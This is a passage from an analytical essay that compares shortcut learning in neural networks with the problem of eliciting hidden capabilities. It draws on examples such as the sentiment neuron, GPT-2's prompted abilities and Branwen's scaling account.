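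Hendrycks and colleagues considered the problem new. They wrote that the limits of early models were often trivial to know, since a network trained to recognize handwritten digits can do little else. Near the end of their paper, they listed emergent capabilities among the new problems created by recent progress.

That is true of digit classifiers, whose limits were trivial to know, but it oversimplifies the history. It was not trivial to know the limits of the network with the sentiment neuron, or of GPT-2, which picked up French without anyone planning it. But these cases were unusual for their time and neither ability was dangerous, so it is understandable that safety researchers saw a new problem when GPT-3 arrived.

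### Shortcuts are the wrong way round

A lack of citations does not show whether the comparison is good, because later writers could have missed a real similarity or preferred recent examples.

Shortcuts are a poor fit for capability elicitation. A network that relies on tray colour gets a test score that overstates its ability, whereas elicitation is concerned with abilities that stay hidden when a poor prompt makes the score too low. Steinhardt's call for proposals discusses misleading cues under robustness, along with shifts in the data, and puts unexpected capabilities under a separate heading.

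The two searches do have the same logical form. A person testing for shortcuts wants to know the worst score over all the conditions $c$ that a system might meet:

$$W = \min_{c} s(c)$$

Each new condition can only lower the worst score seen so far, just as each new prompt can only raise the best one. In both searches, only a discovery is conclusive, which is why Branwen could adapt a remark about software bugs. But this pattern is general enough to fit a search for typing errors too, so it only weakly supports any special connection.

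A shortcut can hide an ability. Suppose the apple network has a unit that responds to brown patches, but its last layer gives nearly all the weight to the tray. The company could retrain only the last layer, using a few hundred apples on mixed trays. If accuracy rose from 50% to 90%, the skill was probably already there. If it stayed near 50%, the network may never have learned about skin. The original failure would look the same in both cases. The researchers who studied the horse tag and the hospital X-rays wanted to know what their systems relied on, which is a different question from what else those systems could do.

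Capability elicitation does not fit the pneumonia network at all, because the network was already good at predicting who would die under the usual care, and the danger came from acting on its predictions. Better elicitation might have raised its score without making it any safer. Capability elicitation also fits learned social bias poorly, because people who study bias usually want to know how a system tends to treat different groups, and they can't learn that from the best performance anyone can get out of it.

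### A feature that someone can read

The sentiment neuron is a better example of capability elicitation, if reading a network's internal activity counts as elicitation. Radford and colleagues trained a small classifier on the network's units and found that they could be used to judge sentiment, which the network had not been trained to do. Steinhardt recommended a similar method. He wrote that if a simple function of a code-writing model's internal state predicts where the bugs in its code are, this is strong evidence that the model can detect them.

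There are two problems with that inference. The small classifier may be doing the work itself. An X-ray contains marks that identify the hospital, so a good enough classifier could recover the hospital from the pixels, with no help from a pneumonia network. A fair test compares the classifier's score on the network's activity $h(x)$ with the score of an equally powerful classifier on the raw input $x$:

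$$\text{gain} = s\big(h(x)\big) - s(x)$$

A large gain suggests that the network has done something useful with the input. Steinhardt also asked applicants to include baselines and controls, which would help rule out this kind of mistake.

The other problem is that a network may not use everything that researchers can read from it. It may track whether a sentence is sarcastic only as a by-product of other computations, with no effect on what it writes. To find out whether a network uses a feature, researchers have to change the feature's activity and see whether the output changes. Radford and colleagues did this when they fixed the value of the sentiment neuron, and the network wrote mostly praise or mostly complaints depending on the value. The sentiment neuron is a better case than most readable features because the network used it when writing. Researchers still had to train a classifier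 to turn the feature into a test score.

### Prompted abilities, and one that a test missed

GPT-2 is the early case that best fits capability elicitation. Without changing its weights, people got it to summarize by typing "TL;DR:" and to translate by giving it a few translated sentences, though its training had measured neither task. Its designers did not know how well it would do, and they had no reason to think they had found the best prompts. The main elements of the modern problem were therefore already present in February 2019, although GPT-2 was too weak for the extent of its abilities to matter much.

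In a smaller example of failed elicitation, brief further training did not bring out the hide-and-seek agents' skill at building shelters. The researchers could see that skill by watching the games, but there is often no equivalent way to see a language model's skills.

### A common root

The best argument for treating these cases together is that they all come from a training procedure that keeps whatever reduces error. *The Scaling Hypothesis* gives one account of how that procedure could produce both shortcuts and abilities. On this account, a large network in effect contains a huge number of smaller models. Those that memorise examples or use superficial cues are the easiest to learn, so they dominate early. Training ends at that stage if there is little data, but with enough varied data these models need so many exceptions that a more general method becomes simpler.

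Addition shows how quickly this can happen. A table of the sums of all pairs of whole numbers below 1,000 has a million entries, and one for numbers below 1,000,000 has a trillion, but the procedure for adding digit by digit barely gets longer. A network trained on only a few sums can simply memorise them, while one trained on sums of every size will do better if it learns to add. On this view, the tray-colour shortcut and GPT-3's arithmetic both arise because training favours simple solutions that work, and the data determine which solution that is.

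Branwen sums this up by saying that "neural nets are lazy" and can do far more than people make them do. He mostly means that the same kind of network would learn more from harder training, though the remark sounds like a description of the elicitation gap. A network that has learned only a shortcut does not necessarily also contain the better method. The account is also speculative, since Branwen admits that researchers are still debating why large networks generalise so well.

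Shortcuts and missed abilities are worth treating as separate problems, even if they have the same origin, because they may respond to progress in opposite ways. If Branwen is right, larger models and more varied data should weaken many shortcuts but also give models more abilities for testers to miss. A developer could therefore make a model more reliable while knowing less about what it can do.

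The remedies also differ. A company that knows about the trays can photograph its apples again, but one that suspects its model has an unknown ability has no particular cue to remove. It has to keep trying prompts, tools and training methods until it runs out of time or money. How people use a system matters too. Nobody will stumble on the apple network's leaf detector, but each of GPT-3's users is in effect running elicitation experiments on it, including users who want it to do something harmful.

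The shared origin therefore supports only a limited comparison. The early cases are good evidence that networks learn things their designers did not specify. Only a few cases, almost all involving language models, are evidence that these things may include abilities. A safety researcher in 2018 who had studied every known shortcut would have had good reason to expect more shortcuts, but little reason to expect that a model trained to predict text would translate French.
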